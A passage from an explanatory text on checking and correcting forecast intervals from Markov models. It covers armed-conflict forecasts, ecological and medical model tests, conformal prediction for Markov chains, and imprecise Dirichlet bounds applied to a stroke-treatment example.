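Hegre raised the forecast for the 2050 share from 5% in an earlier version to 7% after the Arab Spring uprisings, because the new conflicts weakened the statistical link between development and peace. A few years of events in one region thus changed a global forecast for four decades ahead.

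### Testing on old data

Before publishing, Hegre and colleagues estimated the model using only the years 1970 to 2000 and forecast 2007 to 2009. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a common measure of ranking, was 0.937. This means the model gave a randomly chosen country in conflict a higher probability of conflict than a randomly chosen country at peace 93.7% of the time.

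They also counted a country as a predicted conflict if its probability of conflict was above a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the model correctly predicted 63% of conflicts and wrongly predicted conflict in 3.0% of peaceful countries. With a threshold of 30%, those rates rose to 79% and 8.5%. For 2009 alone, 20 countries had a probability above 50%, and 16 of them were in conflict.

All of these figures measure discrimination, the ability to tell risky countries from safe ones. They would barely change if the probabilities were badly but consistently wrong. For example, halving every probability would not change the ranking or the area of 0.937, and lowering the thresholds to 25% and 15% would restore the hit rates. But the forecast number of conflicts would also halve, and the global band would be in the wrong place.

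The result of 16 out of 20 is weak evidence about calibration. If twenty countries each have a conflict probability between 50% and 100%, the expected number of conflicts is between 10 and 20, so 16 fits the forecasts, as would almost any other number above 10.

### The first nine years

Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, compared the forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018. They concluded that the predictions were meaningful and reasonably accurate, although the model did worse on minor conflicts than on major ones and missed some broad regional shifts.

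*Can We Predict Civil War?* (Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk, 2021), a summary by the same team, reports that forecasts using a 50% threshold caught 30% of wars and gave false alarms in 0.6% of peaceful cases. With a 30% threshold, they caught nearly 70% of wars, with a false alarm rate of 3.5%.

The model ranked countries about as well in the real forecast as in the earlier test on old data. At the 50% threshold, it caught a much smaller share of conflicts than the 63% it caught in the test, but its false alarm rate was also only a fifth as high. At thresholds with similar false alarm rates, the model caught 63% of conflicts in the test, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%, and nearly 70% in the real forecast, with a rate of 3.5%. The real forecast was an easier task, though, because the 2010–2018 period includes forecasts only a year or two ahead, while the test looked seven to nine years ahead.

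What changed was the level of the probabilities. The published rates are enough for a rough calibration check, if we assume 170 countries of which 15% are in conflict in an average year. That makes 25.5 countries in conflict and 144.5 at peace. In the real forecast, moving the threshold from 50% down to 30% catches another 40% of the conflicts, about 10 countries, and adds 2.9% of the peaceful countries, about 4. So about 14 countries a year had a forecast probability between 30% and 50%, and about 10 of them were in conflict. The same calculation for every range gives:

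| Forecast probability | 2007–2009: countries | In conflict | 2010–2018: countries | In conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 20 | 79% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% to 50% | 12 | 34% | 14 | 71% |
| Below 30% | 138 | 4% | 147 | 5% |

In the old data, a third of the countries with forecast probabilities in the middle range were in conflict, as expected. For the real forecast, about 70% of such countries turned out to be in conflict, well above the range's upper limit of 50%, so their probabilities were too low.

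Wars last for years, so observing 14 countries for nine years provides closer to 14 independent tests than 126. If each country had an independent 40% chance of conflict, the chance that at least ten would be in conflict is only about 2%. An upheaval that affects several countries at once would make such a result more likely.

The calculation also assumes that "wars" in the summary means conflicts of either size, which is how Nygård and colleagues use the word. If the hit rates referred only to major wars, which might affect 4% of countries, the share in the middle range would be about 37% and there would be no sign of miscalibration.

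### Where the forecasts went wrong

Nygård and colleagues count the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011 among their model's failures. They list a conflict in Burkina Faso and the end of the one in Sri Lanka among its successes. The model also identified most of the minor conflicts that would grow past 1,000 deaths a year, such as those in Niger and the Central African Republic. They find it better at predicting where wars will occur than when, as one would expect, because predictors such as infant mortality and education differ greatly between countries but change slowly within them.

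The predictors did not include political upheaval, which can hit neighbouring countries in the same year. The simulation allows conflict to spread, but only after a first war has broken out, so it has no shared factor that affects several countries at once, as the weather affected all the engineer's machines.

The University of Oslo's account lists seven conflicts that would probably be over within five years, including those in Libya, Syria and Iraq. All three countries were at war in 2016. Suppose the model had given each a 30% chance of still being in conflict. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance that all three countries would still be in conflict would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. If a common cause determined all three, it would be 30%. The band for the region should therefore be much wider in the second case, even though the probabilities for single countries are the same.

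Forecasts for one country are almost impossible to check. According to Nygård and colleagues, the model gave the United States about a 10% probability of civil war each year. The probability of nine years without one would be 0.9⁹, or 39%, if the years were independent, and higher if conflict tends to persist. The nine peaceful years are therefore consistent with a forecast of 10%, although they fit a forecast of 1% better.

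### Did the world stay inside the band?

The headline results of the 2021 evaluation don't include a coverage rate for the band around the global share, but we can still compare the central forecast with later records. Linear interpolation between 15% in 2009 and 7% in 2050 gives about 13% in 2018 and 12% in 2024.

The decline in armed conflict did not continue. In *Peace on Earth?*, Hegre and Nygård (2014) still expected it to last another 40 to 90 years and thought climate change or geopolitical shifts were unlikely to alter it dramatically. Gates, Nygård and colleagues (2016) reported in *Trends in Armed Conflict, 1946–2014* that the numbers of conflicts and battle deaths had both risen since 2013, though they thought the long-term causes of the decline were still operating.

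The rise has continued. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose records the model was built on, counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most in a series that starts in 1946. Most were internal, but a few were wars between states, which the forecast didn't cover. The conflicts took place in 36 countries, or 18% to 21% of the world's countries depending on how many small states are included, compared with a forecast of about 12%.

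Twelve percent of 170 countries is about 20. If countries were independent, the standard deviation of the number in conflict would be at most √(170 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 4.2, and lower if some countries are much riskier than others. A 95% interval would then have an upper limit of about 28. For the interval to reach 36, the standard deviation would have to be about 8, so parameter uncertainty, contagion and differences between models would have to add almost three times as much variance as independent outbreaks do.

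Whether a particular interval was wide enough to include what happened matters less than it seems, because we observe only one outcome. Most countries in conflict one year are still in conflict the next, so the years above the central forecast count as a single large miss, though they do show that the forecast's direction was wrong for that period. A correct 95% interval would miss one path in 20, so the miss could be chance, but it is more plausible that the relationship between development and peace was weaker than the data up to 2009 suggested, as Hegre himself began to argue after the Arab Spring.

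### Shorter horizons and more outcomes

Forecasts a few months ahead can be tested more often. Hegre later led the Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. Hegre et al. (2021) evaluated the system and found that its overall predictive performance was in line with their expectations. Such an evaluation has to cover discrimination as well as calibration, because a forecaster who gave every country the same 15% each year could be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide where to send peacekeepers.

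Entrants in the VIEWS Prediction Challenge of 2023/24 had to forecast a whole probability distribution of the number of deaths. According to PRIO, 13 research institutions contributed. They made forecasts for months that had already been observed and for July 2024 to June 2025, which was still in the future. A Markov simulation suits such a contest well because its stored runs are already a sample from the forecast distribution.

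Coverage is a poor measure for forecasts of deaths from armed conflict, because most countries have none in a typical month. Suppose 90 of 100 countries have no deaths in a given month and the other ten have 200 each. A forecaster who gives the interval "0 to 0" for every country achieves exactly the coverage a 90% interval should have, but misses all ten countries with deaths.

The interval score exposes this. For a 90% interval, each death outside the limits costs 2/0.10 = 20 points.

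| Interval for the 90 peaceful countries | Interval for the ten at war | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 90% | 400 |
| 0 to 0 | 50 to 500 | 100% | 45 |
| 0 to 0 | 100 to 300 | 100% | 20 |

Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster comes last by a wide margin. The two good forecasters differ by 250 points in each country at war, but by only 25 on average, because the peaceful countries add nothing to the difference. A small difference in average scores can hide a large one in the countries at war, where forecasts matter most. Reporting separate scores for the countries with violence helps, but only alongside the overall scores. Selecting countries after seeing the deaths rewards forecasters who predict too much violence, because their false alarms in peaceful countries are left out.

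A year of monthly forecasts for 170 countries gives 2,040 outcomes but far fewer independent tests, because a war in July is usually still going on in August. Even so, the outcomes include many more separate conflicts than the forecast to 2050 has global paths, and each year adds new outcomes.

### Plant and animal populations

Ecologists have tested forecast intervals more directly. In *Ability of matrix models to explain the past and predict the future of plant populations*, Crone, Ellis and colleagues (2013) modelled 82 populations of 20 plant species using the survival, growth and reproduction of individually marked plants. They forecast the size of each population at least five years after the data ended and compared the forecasts with later counts. Only 40% of the observed sizes fell within the forecasts' 95% limits.

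This gap is too large to be bad luck. Even if populations of the same species always succeeded or failed together, leaving 20 independent tests, we would expect 19 successes, not eight. If the forecasts were right on average and the errors were roughly normal, the errors must have been almost four times (1.96/0.52) as spread out as the intervals implied.

Forecasts based on more plants or more years of data were no better, so parameter uncertainty was not the main cause of the errors. The errors were larger where the environment had changed more between data collection and the forecast period. The fleet owner with hot summers had the same problem.

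An earlier test had a more encouraging result. Brook, O'Grady and colleagues (2000), in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology*, fitted models to the first half of each of 21 long population records and forecast the second half. The predicted risks of decline closely matched the proportion of populations that declined, and the forecast population sizes were not significantly biased.

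The two results are compatible. Brook and colleagues mainly tested whether the forecasts were right on average across populations, which is possible even if every interval is too narrow, as long as overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Their test could also have missed a moderate bias. If each of 21 populations has an even chance of decline, the number that decline has a standard deviation of 2.3. If every forecast probability of decline were 20 percentage points too low, the predicted number of declines would be too low by 4.2 on average, which is less than two standard deviations.

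### Disease models and later trials

At the Mount Hood Diabetes Challenge, a series of meetings, health economists run their models on the patients of completed trials and compare the simulated complications with the recorded ones. A trial that finished after the model was built is a better test than one used to build it, since a model should reproduce the data it was built from.

These comparisons usually check whether the model's central forecast is close to the trial result. To test the interval, the analyst also has to account for the size of the trial. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of patients will have a complication within five years, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points from parameter uncertainty. In a later trial of 500 patients, 25% have one.

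| Interval | Range | Does it contain the value it is compared with? |
|---|---|---|
| Model's 95% interval for the expected share | 16.1% to 23.9% | No, the trial result is 25% |
| Trial's own 95% confidence interval | 21.2% to 28.8% | No, the model's forecast is 20% |
| Model's 95% prediction interval for 500 patients | 14.7% to 25.3% | Yes, the trial result is 25% |

The model would fail the first two checks because each ignores one source of uncertainty. Only the third check compares the observed result with a range meant to contain it.

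One trial can't establish coverage, and several complications in the same trial don't count as separate tests, because patients whose blood sugar is better controlled than the model predicts will probably have fewer heart attacks, fewer strokes and less kidney disease. A convincing test would need prediction intervals for dozens of separate trials or registries, fixed before the results were known. The probabilistic sensitivity analyses that agencies require for new treatments have not been tested this way. Most of them also forecast costs and life years over a patient's whole lifetime, and few trials are long enough to observe that.

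### Students and staff

Universities forecast graduation with Markov models in which each year of study is a state, and graduating and dropping out are absorbing states. In one such application, the Monte Carlo intervals were 33% to 44% narrower than those from the traditional method, but comparing widths does not test coverage, which is how often the intervals contain the actual outcome.

If the traditional 95% intervals were calibrated, intervals with the same centre that are 33% narrower would contain the outcome 81% of the time, and intervals 44% narrower would contain it 73% of the time. If the narrower intervals were calibrated instead, the traditional ones would contain the outcome more than 99% of the time. Both methods use the same student records, so we can't tell from the widths alone which intervals are calibrated.

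Universities can test their forecast intervals using records of past entering classes. They can estimate the transition matrix from the years before each class arrived, forecast the class's graduation rate and compare the interval with the actual rate. Over 20 classes, we would expect calibrated 95% intervals to contain the actual rate about 19 times, and intervals with 81% coverage about 16 times. If the errors are independent, the intervals with 81% coverage would still have about a 24% chance of containing at least 18 of the 20 rates, so a single university might not be able to tell the two apart.

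Staff planners can test their forecasts in the same way, treating each year's recruits as a cohort. In the British Civil Service examples from the 1970s, the largest errors came from specifying the parameters, such as future rates of leaving. A test on old records would include those errors only if the planner used the rates expected at the time, not the rates that actually occurred.

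## What can correct or replace the simulated interval?

The forecast intervals for plant populations contained only 40% of the later counts, but forecasters can use a record like that to correct the next interval. If past errors were four times as large as the intervals implied, they can widen the next one accordingly. This correction keeps the Markov model and its simulation. Two other methods replace the simulated interval. Conformal prediction compares possible futures with rearrangements of the observed history, and imprecise Markov models use a set of transition matrices instead of a distribution over them.

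### Correcting an interval with past errors

Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, build intervals around the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of growth and inflation. For a 95% interval, the method works like this:

1. Collect past forecasts with the same horizon and their outcomes.
2. Calculate the absolute size of each error.
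3. Find the size that 95% of these errors do not exceed.
4. Add it to the new forecast and subtract it from the new forecast.

When the interval for a longer horizon is narrower than the one for a shorter horizon, one study averages the two. Its intervals had close to the stated coverage. A long record makes the intervals more stable, while a short one reflects recent conditions better.

*Extending Conformal Prediction to Hidden Markov Models with Exact Validity* (Nettasinghe, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of a ranking argument that determines how much history is needed. Suppose the engineer has 19 past errors and one new error, and each of the 20 is equally likely to be the largest. An interval that extends as far from the forecast as the largest past error then contains the outcome with probability 19/20, or 95%. With n past errors, the argument supports coverage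 of at most n/(n+1), so a 95% interval needs at least 19, and with exactly 19 its width depends on a single error.

Absolute errors can widen or narrow the interval but not shift it. Signed errors can correct a bias, but this requires at least 39 past forecasts, because each end of the interval must cut off 1/40 of the errors. Becker and colleagues prefer absolute errors because an interval based on few signed errors may exclude the forecast itself.

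For long horizons, a sufficient record of past forecasts is hard to get. Nineteen ten-year forecasts that don't overlap take 190 years, unless the forecaster has separate cohorts whose errors are close to independent. Nobody has such a record for forecasts of armed conflict 40 years ahead.

Past fleets may also have differed in size, and an error of ten percentage points is more surprising for 5,000 machines than for 50. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) divides each past error by the spread of the model's forecast, separately for each horizon, then fits a model to the scaled errors so that a run of large errors widens the next interval. The engineer can use the first step alone, which is simpler. For 50 new machines, the model forecasts that 55% will have failed after ten months, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points from parameter and process uncertainty.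 If the largest of 19 scaled errors was 2.6, the interval runs from 22% to 89%, instead of from 30% to 80%.

Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, correct the whole forecast distribution using past PIT values. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and G(p) is the share of past outcomes with a PIT value of at most p, the corrected distribution is

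F*(y) = G(F(y)).

For example, if 10% of past outcomes fell below the forecasts' 2.5% quantiles, the corrected distribution gives values below a new forecast's 2.5% quantile a probability of 10%, which moves the lower limit of the interval down. The upper limit can move by a different amount, so this method also corrects bias.

Rumack and colleagues tested this correction method on 27 influenza forecasters over nine seasons. For each correction, they used PIT values from all 11 locations in the other eight seasons, within three weeks of the same point in the season. That gives up to 616 values, but they come from only eight seasons. To avoid overfitting, they combined the observed G with a smooth curve and with no correction. Forecasts one to four weeks ahead improved for almost all forecasters. Forecasts of seasonal quantities, such as the week of the peak, improved for about three quarters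 of them.

This correction works poorly when the simulated intervals are far too narrow, because it only reweights results that the simulation produced. If the errors are normal and the intervals are about half as wide as they should be, the corrected limits lie 3.8 of the simulation's standard deviations from the centre, and fewer than one run in 10,000 falls beyond each limit. Scaling the interval by past errors avoids this problem.

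All these corrections rely on future errors resembling past ones. A bank that collected its errors in the calm years 1995 to 1999 would still have been unprepared for a recession. Some methods widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after hits. In a version described in *Feature Fitted Online Conformal Prediction for Deep Time Series Forecasting Model* (2025), one outcome changes the confidence level by at most half a percentage point. That may suit hourly forecasts, but with one outcome a year the adjustment would take decades.

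Intervals with correct average coverage can still have poor coverage in the cases that matter most, such as the few countries at war when most are at peace. Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2024), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, divide the possible numbers of deaths into ranges and calibrate each range separately. This makes coverage more even across the ranges but also slightly widens the intervals. It also requires more historical data, because each range needs enough past errors for its own calibration.

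### Rearranging a Markov chain

Conformal prediction generalises the ranking argument. It requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the observations is equally probable. The months of a Markov chain aren't exchangeable, because the next state depends on the present one. Nettasinghe and colleagues found that blocks of months can still be exchangeable.

In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues apply the idea to armed conflict. They assign each country to one of four states every month, depending on whether the fighting caused any deaths in that month and in the month before:

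| State | Deaths last month | Deaths this month | Possible states next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace (P) | No | No | P or E |
| Escalation (E) | No | Yes | W or D |
| War (W) | Yes | Yes | W or D |
| De-escalation (D) | Yes | No | P or E |

Consider the ten-month sequence P P E D P E W W D P. It ends in peace, so we start a new block at every P:

[P] [P E D] [P E W W D] [P]

The last block stays where it is, and the others can change places:

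[P E W W D] [P] [P E D] [P]

Both sequences start in peace and contain the same transitions: one from P to P, two from P to E, two from D to P, and one each from E to D, E to W, W to W and W to D. Reordering the blocks cannot change these counts, because every block starts with P and is followed by a P. The probability of a sequence in a Markov chain is the probability of its first state times the product of its transition probabilities. The two sequences are therefore equally probable under any transition matrix, so the forecaster doesn't need to know the true one.

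To forecast the next six months, the computer tests every possible six-month future:

1. Add the candidate future to the observed history.
2. Estimate the transition matrix from the combined sequence.
3. Divide the sequence into blocks that begin with the candidate's final state.
4. Rearrange the blocks in many ways, and score how unusual the last six months are in each arrangement.
5. Keep the candidate if its own score is not among the most extreme 5%, for a 95% set.

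The result is a set of complete sequences that contains the true future with at least 95% probability if the data come from a Markov chain with constant transition probabilities. With K arrangements, the coverage is at most 1/K above the target. This guarantee holds whatever the true transition matrix is, whereas a Bayesian interval has its stated coverage only on average over the prior. In Nettasinghe and colleagues' simulations with hidden states, coverage stayed within three percentage points of the 80% target, even with only 60 observations.

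The method is robust only to errors in the estimated matrix, though Basarkar and colleagues call it robust to a wrong model. If a country has become more prone to war since 1990, or if long wars are harder to end than short ones, the rearranged histories are not equally probable and the guarantee fails.

*Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) describes a related method that gives forecast intervals for one step ahead. Its coverage is approximate, and the theory requires the influence of the past to fade over time.

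### Conformal sets against plug-in sets

Basarkar and colleagues compared the conformal method with a plug-in forecast, which adds sequences to the set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches the target. The plug-in forecast uses a single estimated transition matrix, so the study does not test Monte Carlo simulation with uncertain transition probabilities.

The simulation used the average of 86 countries' estimated matrices as the true transition matrix. For each horizon from one to six months, it generated 500 sequences, with 200 months as the history and the following months as the test. The conformal method's reliability curves stayed close to the diagonal at every horizon. The plug-in sets contained the outcome more often than the target coverage, mainly at low targets and short horizons.

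As in forecasts for a single month, the sets can grow only in whole steps of probability, and these steps are larger at short horizons. For a country at peace, the probability of three more peaceful months is 0.895³, or 72%, so this sequence alone meets a target of 50% or 70%. Over six months, the probability of uninterrupted peace is 51%, and the next most probable sequence adds only 6%, so the set can come closer to its target.

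Each state has two possible successors, which makes 2⁶ = 64 possible six-month futures. The sets contained the following average numbers of them:

| Target coverage | Conformal | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 24.5 | 10.4 |
| 85% | 35.5 | 18.2 |
| 95% | 50.2 | 33.9 |

A 95% conformal set excludes only about 14 of the 64 futures. At low coverage targets, the plug-in sets were much smaller and still contained the outcome at least as often as required, so a forecaster would have little reason to prefer the better-calibrated conformal sets. Ordinary conformal prediction, which ignores the order of the months, did worse than both, and its 95% set included all 64 futures.

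Some of the conformal sets were also empty. At a one-month horizon and a 55% target, the sets contained 0.86 states on average, so at least 14% contained none. A calibrated method can produce empty sets, but they are useless to someone who has to plan for next month.

The conformal sets may be large partly because of the scoring rule. It averages the probabilities of the six future states, each calculated from the present state, and doesn't account for how likely the moves between successive months are. Nettasinghe and colleagues note that scores based on the joint probability of several months can produce smaller sets and keep the guarantee.

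For the test on real data, Basarkar and colleagues used records up to December 2024 for the 86 countries to forecast the next one to six months. The conformal sets' coverage was again close to the target, and the plug-in sets' coverage was again too high when the target was low. But at a target of 100%, the plug-in sets missed some outcomes, because transitions absent from a country's history had an estimated probability of zero. A Dirichlet prior would have avoided these misses.

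With 86 independent countries, an observed coverage of 80% has a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. All the countries were observed in the same half-year, so the test can't show how the sets would perform when many wars break out together.

Basarkar and colleagues also forecast a full year ahead for Ethiopia and the Central African Republic. Most sequences in the conformal sets ended outside peace, which they interpret as a high chance of conflict. But the sequences in a set are not equally probable, so the share that end outside peace is not the probability of conflict. From any starting state, a quarter of all possible twelve-month sequences end in peace, so in a set that included every sequence, three quarters would end outside peace even for the safest country.

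### A country that has never left peace

Basarkar and colleagues excluded 105 countries that were almost always at peace, leaving 86. The conformal set for Sweden, which was at peace in all 420 months of its record, shows why they left such countries out.

If a candidate future ends in peace, every peaceful month of the record is a separate block. The method can then compare the candidate with a huge number of arrangements, and it rejects every such future except uninterrupted peace. If a candidate ends in war, no block in the record begins with war, so the 420 months become a single piece that cannot move. Often the only arrangement left is the original one. With no other arrangement for comparison, the method accepts the candidate at random with a probability equal to the target coverage.

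Of the 64 possible futures, 48 end outside peace, and Sweden's 80% set includes many of them. The set looks much the same with only six months of history. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the forecast is useless. The plug-in method errs in the opposite direction, predicting permanent peace with certainty whether the history contains six peaceful months or 420.

Drawing the transition probabilities from a Bayesian posterior gives different forecasts for the two records. With a uniform prior on the probability of staying at peace, the chance of six more peaceful months after n peaceful transitions is (n+1)/(n+7). This is 99% after 420 peaceful months (419 transitions) and 50% after six (five transitions). The second figure depends heavily on the prior, but the forecast does take into account the amount of evidence.

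Absorbing states cause the same difficulty as Sweden's peace. A machine fails only once, so its history contains no earlier failure at which a block could begin. For the same reason, rearranging blocks does not help forecast a single patient's death or a single borrower's default. An engineer who has complete histories of many similar machines can use ordinary conformal prediction, treating each history as one observation.

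### A set of matrices instead of a distribution

The choice of prior matters most when a transition has never been observed. With an imprecise Markov model, the analyst doesn't have to choose a single prior. Instead, the analyst keeps every transition matrix they consider compatible with the evidence and calculates the lowest and highest expected outcome across these matrices.

The Imprecise Dirichlet Model is one way to build the set from counts. As *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) explains, it fixes the total prior weight s but allows every division of that weight among the states. For a transition with count n in a row with total N, the posterior mean then lies between

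n/(N+s) and (n+s)/(N+s).

With s = 2, the yearly default probability for the bank that saw no defaults among 200 borrowers is between 0 and 2/202 (1.0%). For the engineer's working row, the probability of staying is between 0.863 and 0.882, and that of sudden failure is between 0.020 and 0.039. The row's three probabilities must still sum to 1, so they cannot all take their upper values at once. Structural zeros get no weight.

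The bounds on a forecast come from working backwards. To find the lowest share of new machines that have not failed after two months, the engineer gives each state a value at the end: 1 for working, 1 for worn and 0 for failed. One month earlier, the value of each state is the average of these final values under the least favourable row. Adding both units of prior weight to failure gives

- working: (88 + 10)/102 = 0.961
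- worn: 30/42 = 0.714

Going back one more month, the lowest probability that a working machine survives both months is (88 × 0.961 + 10 × 0.714)/102 = 0.899, so at most 10.1% of the fleet is expected to fail within two months. Choosing the most favourable rows instead gives a lower bound of 6.0%. The plug-in forecast is 6.3%.

De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur prove in *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* that this recursion gives exact bounds, with a computing time proportional to the number of steps. Trying all combinations would take far longer, because even using only the six most extreme matrices each month gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, sequences over ten months.

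The recursion allows a different matrix at each step. This does not change the bounds on the failed share, which are 53% and 64% after ten months, because the least favourable rows are the same every month. It does raise the highest possible worn share slightly, from 19.0% if one matrix must apply throughout to 19.6%. The higher value comes from keeping machines working for the first five months and then wearing them out as fast as the set allows.

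Bounds that allow the matrix to change are never narrower than bounds for a fixed matrix. Monte Carlo intervals, by contrast, become too narrow if the simulation redraws a constant probability every year. The recursion for the bounds does not assume that the years are independent, so it includes the case in which every year is bad.

### The stroke example

Iskandar applied this method to a treatment that closes a small hole in the heart to prevent further strokes. In two trials, patients who had the procedure suffered no strokes in about 1,429 patient-years, while those treated only with drugs suffered 20 in about 1,413. With s = 2, the method gives a yearly stroke probability of 0 to 0.14% after closure and 1.41% to 1.55% with drugs alone.

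The model has three states (no further stroke, after a stroke, and dead) and covers seven years. A quality-adjusted life year is valued at $150,000, and the procedure costs $15,000. Treating the observed zero as the true probability gives closure a net benefit of $167 per patient, which favors the procedure. Over the whole set of matrices, however, the bounds on the net benefit are −$1,387 and $1,618, so its sign is undetermined. The same is true for any value of a quality-adjusted life year between about $127,600 and $173,500.

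These bounds give the range of posterior means under different priors. They have no coverage probability and leave out most of the sampling error. The drug group had 20 strokes, a count with a standard error of √20, or 4.5 strokes. Iskandar's results imply that each additional stroke in that group would raise the net benefit of closure by about $740, so the standard error corresponds to $3,300. A 95% interval from Monte Carlo draws would therefore extend about $6,500 either side of the estimate and be roughly four times as wide as Iskandar's bounds.

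The upper limit for closure is also lower than it may seem. If the true stroke probability were 0.14% a year, about 14% of trials this size would still have no strokes.

The width of the bounds depends on the choice of s. With s = 1, they run from −$611 to $894. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) argue in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* that with s = 2, the upper limit falls too fast when an event has not been observed. They studied machines with four components and assumed beforehand that at most 1.5% of failures would involve three components at once. After 36 failures without such a case, s = 2 lowered that limit to 0.08%, while s = 10 lowered it to 0.33%. They consider values from 1 to 10 reasonable for their application. In the stroke example, s = 10 would raise the upper limit for closure from 0.14% to 0.7% a year.

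### Fewer wrong decisions, but more undecided ones

Iskandar also simulated trials in which closure reduces the yearly stroke probability from 1.4% to 1.0%, too little to justify its cost. The true net benefit of closure is −$10,790, so the correct decision is drugs alone. He generated 16,000 trials for each trial size, from 25 to 3,200 patient-years per group.

With about 50 patient-years per group, the plug-in model recommended closure in up to a third of the trials, mainly because closure often looked perfectly effective by chance. The expected numbers of strokes are 0.5 with closure and 0.7 with drugs, so the chance of seeing none with closure and at least one with drugs is 0.61 × 0.50, or 31%. Using the posterior mean from a single symmetric prior barely reduced the errors.

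Decisions based on the bounds were wrong in fewer than 5% of trials at every size, because the method makes no recommendation when the bounds include zero. As the trials grew, the undecided cases disappeared and all the methods chose correctly. In the undecided cases, though, someone still has to choose a treatment, and the bounds don't provide a probability to guide that choice.

The low error rate also depends on the large difference between the treatments. The bounds narrow in proportion to 1/N, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Suppose the true net benefit were −$500 in trials as large as the two real ones. With a standard error of $3,300, both bounds would be positive about a quarter of the time, leading to a wrong recommendation of closure. Each mistake would cause only a small loss, but the method's output would not reveal it.

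To get bounds with a stated coverage, an analyst can build the set of transition matrices from confidence intervals. If the set contains the true matrix in 95% of samples, the bounds contain the true expected outcome in at least 95% of samples. In *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction*, Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) use confidence intervals for transition probabilities to calculate intervals for the reliability of software. These intervals are wide when there are few observations. In their illustration, the 99% interval for a web server's success probability runs from 0.76 to 0.98, which is too wide to show whether the server meets a requirement of 0.92. Their program then selects components for further testing, based on how strongly each component affects the result and how much it costs to test.

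### Compared with Monte Carlo draws

| Method | Main assumption | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo draws | The model and the prior are reasonable | Transition counts or other evidence on the probabilities | A full distribution of outcomes |
| Past errors | New errors resemble old ones | At least 19 comparable forecasts and outcomes for a 95% interval | An interval or a corrected distribution |
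| Conformal prediction with blocks | A Markov chain with constant probabilities | One history that returns to its states many times | A set of sequences with guaranteed coverage |
| Set of matrices | The true matrix lies in the set | Counts and a value of s, or limits for each row | The lowest and highest expected outcome |

Using past forecast errors is the only way to correct for a wrong model without identifying what is wrong with it. It is the best choice for a forecaster with a long record at the right horizon, such as a bank that forecasts defaults every year for many separate portfolios. For a new treatment or a forecast several decades ahead, no such record exists, so Monte Carlo draws are more practical.

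A set of matrices is most useful as a check on those draws. Iskandar recommends reporting the bounds alongside an analysis of parameter uncertainty, since the two are used to answer different questions. The engineer can also combine them by repeating the simulation with the most and least favourable divisions of the prior weight. With s = 2 and a normal approximation, the 95% interval for the expected failed share after ten months is 33% to 74% under the most favourable prior and 45% to 84% under the least favourable one, so reporting 33% to 84% would cover both.
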